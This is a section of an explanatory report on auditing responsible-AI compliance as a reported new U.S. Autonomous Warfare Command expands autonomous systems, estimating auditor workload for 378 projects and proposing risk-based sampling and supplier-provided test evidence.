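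### Auditing a larger force

Checking whether the principles were followed will soon take more work. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planned command is meant to spread autonomous and robotic systems rapidly across the whole American force, link operators directly with entrepreneurs, and move spending decisions closer to frontline units. That could help human-centered design, since developers would hear from users within days. But more people would make the decisions an auditor has to trace, and the machines would change more often.

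A memo of November 30, 2026 calls for consultation with Congress by the end of December and a nominee for commander by January 7, so that the command can be operating by October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the memo says the secretary can delegate the authorities already available. None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns testing or audit, though the guidance the services are due to receive may cover them.

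If an audit takes two weeks, one auditor can finish about 22 a year. Three people would need almost six years to audit the 378 projects reported so far, and a vehicle with monthly software updates would have changed nearly 70 times by then. Ten people would need under two years. The responsible AI division was never supposed to inspect every project itself, but audits will take the components just as long.

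A new command could audit every weapon, every vehicle that carries people, and a random sample of everything else. It could also require suppliers to produce the evidence automatically, so each software update arrives with its test results and a list of the requirements it affects. Auditors would then spend less time collecting documents and more time physically inspecting vehicles.
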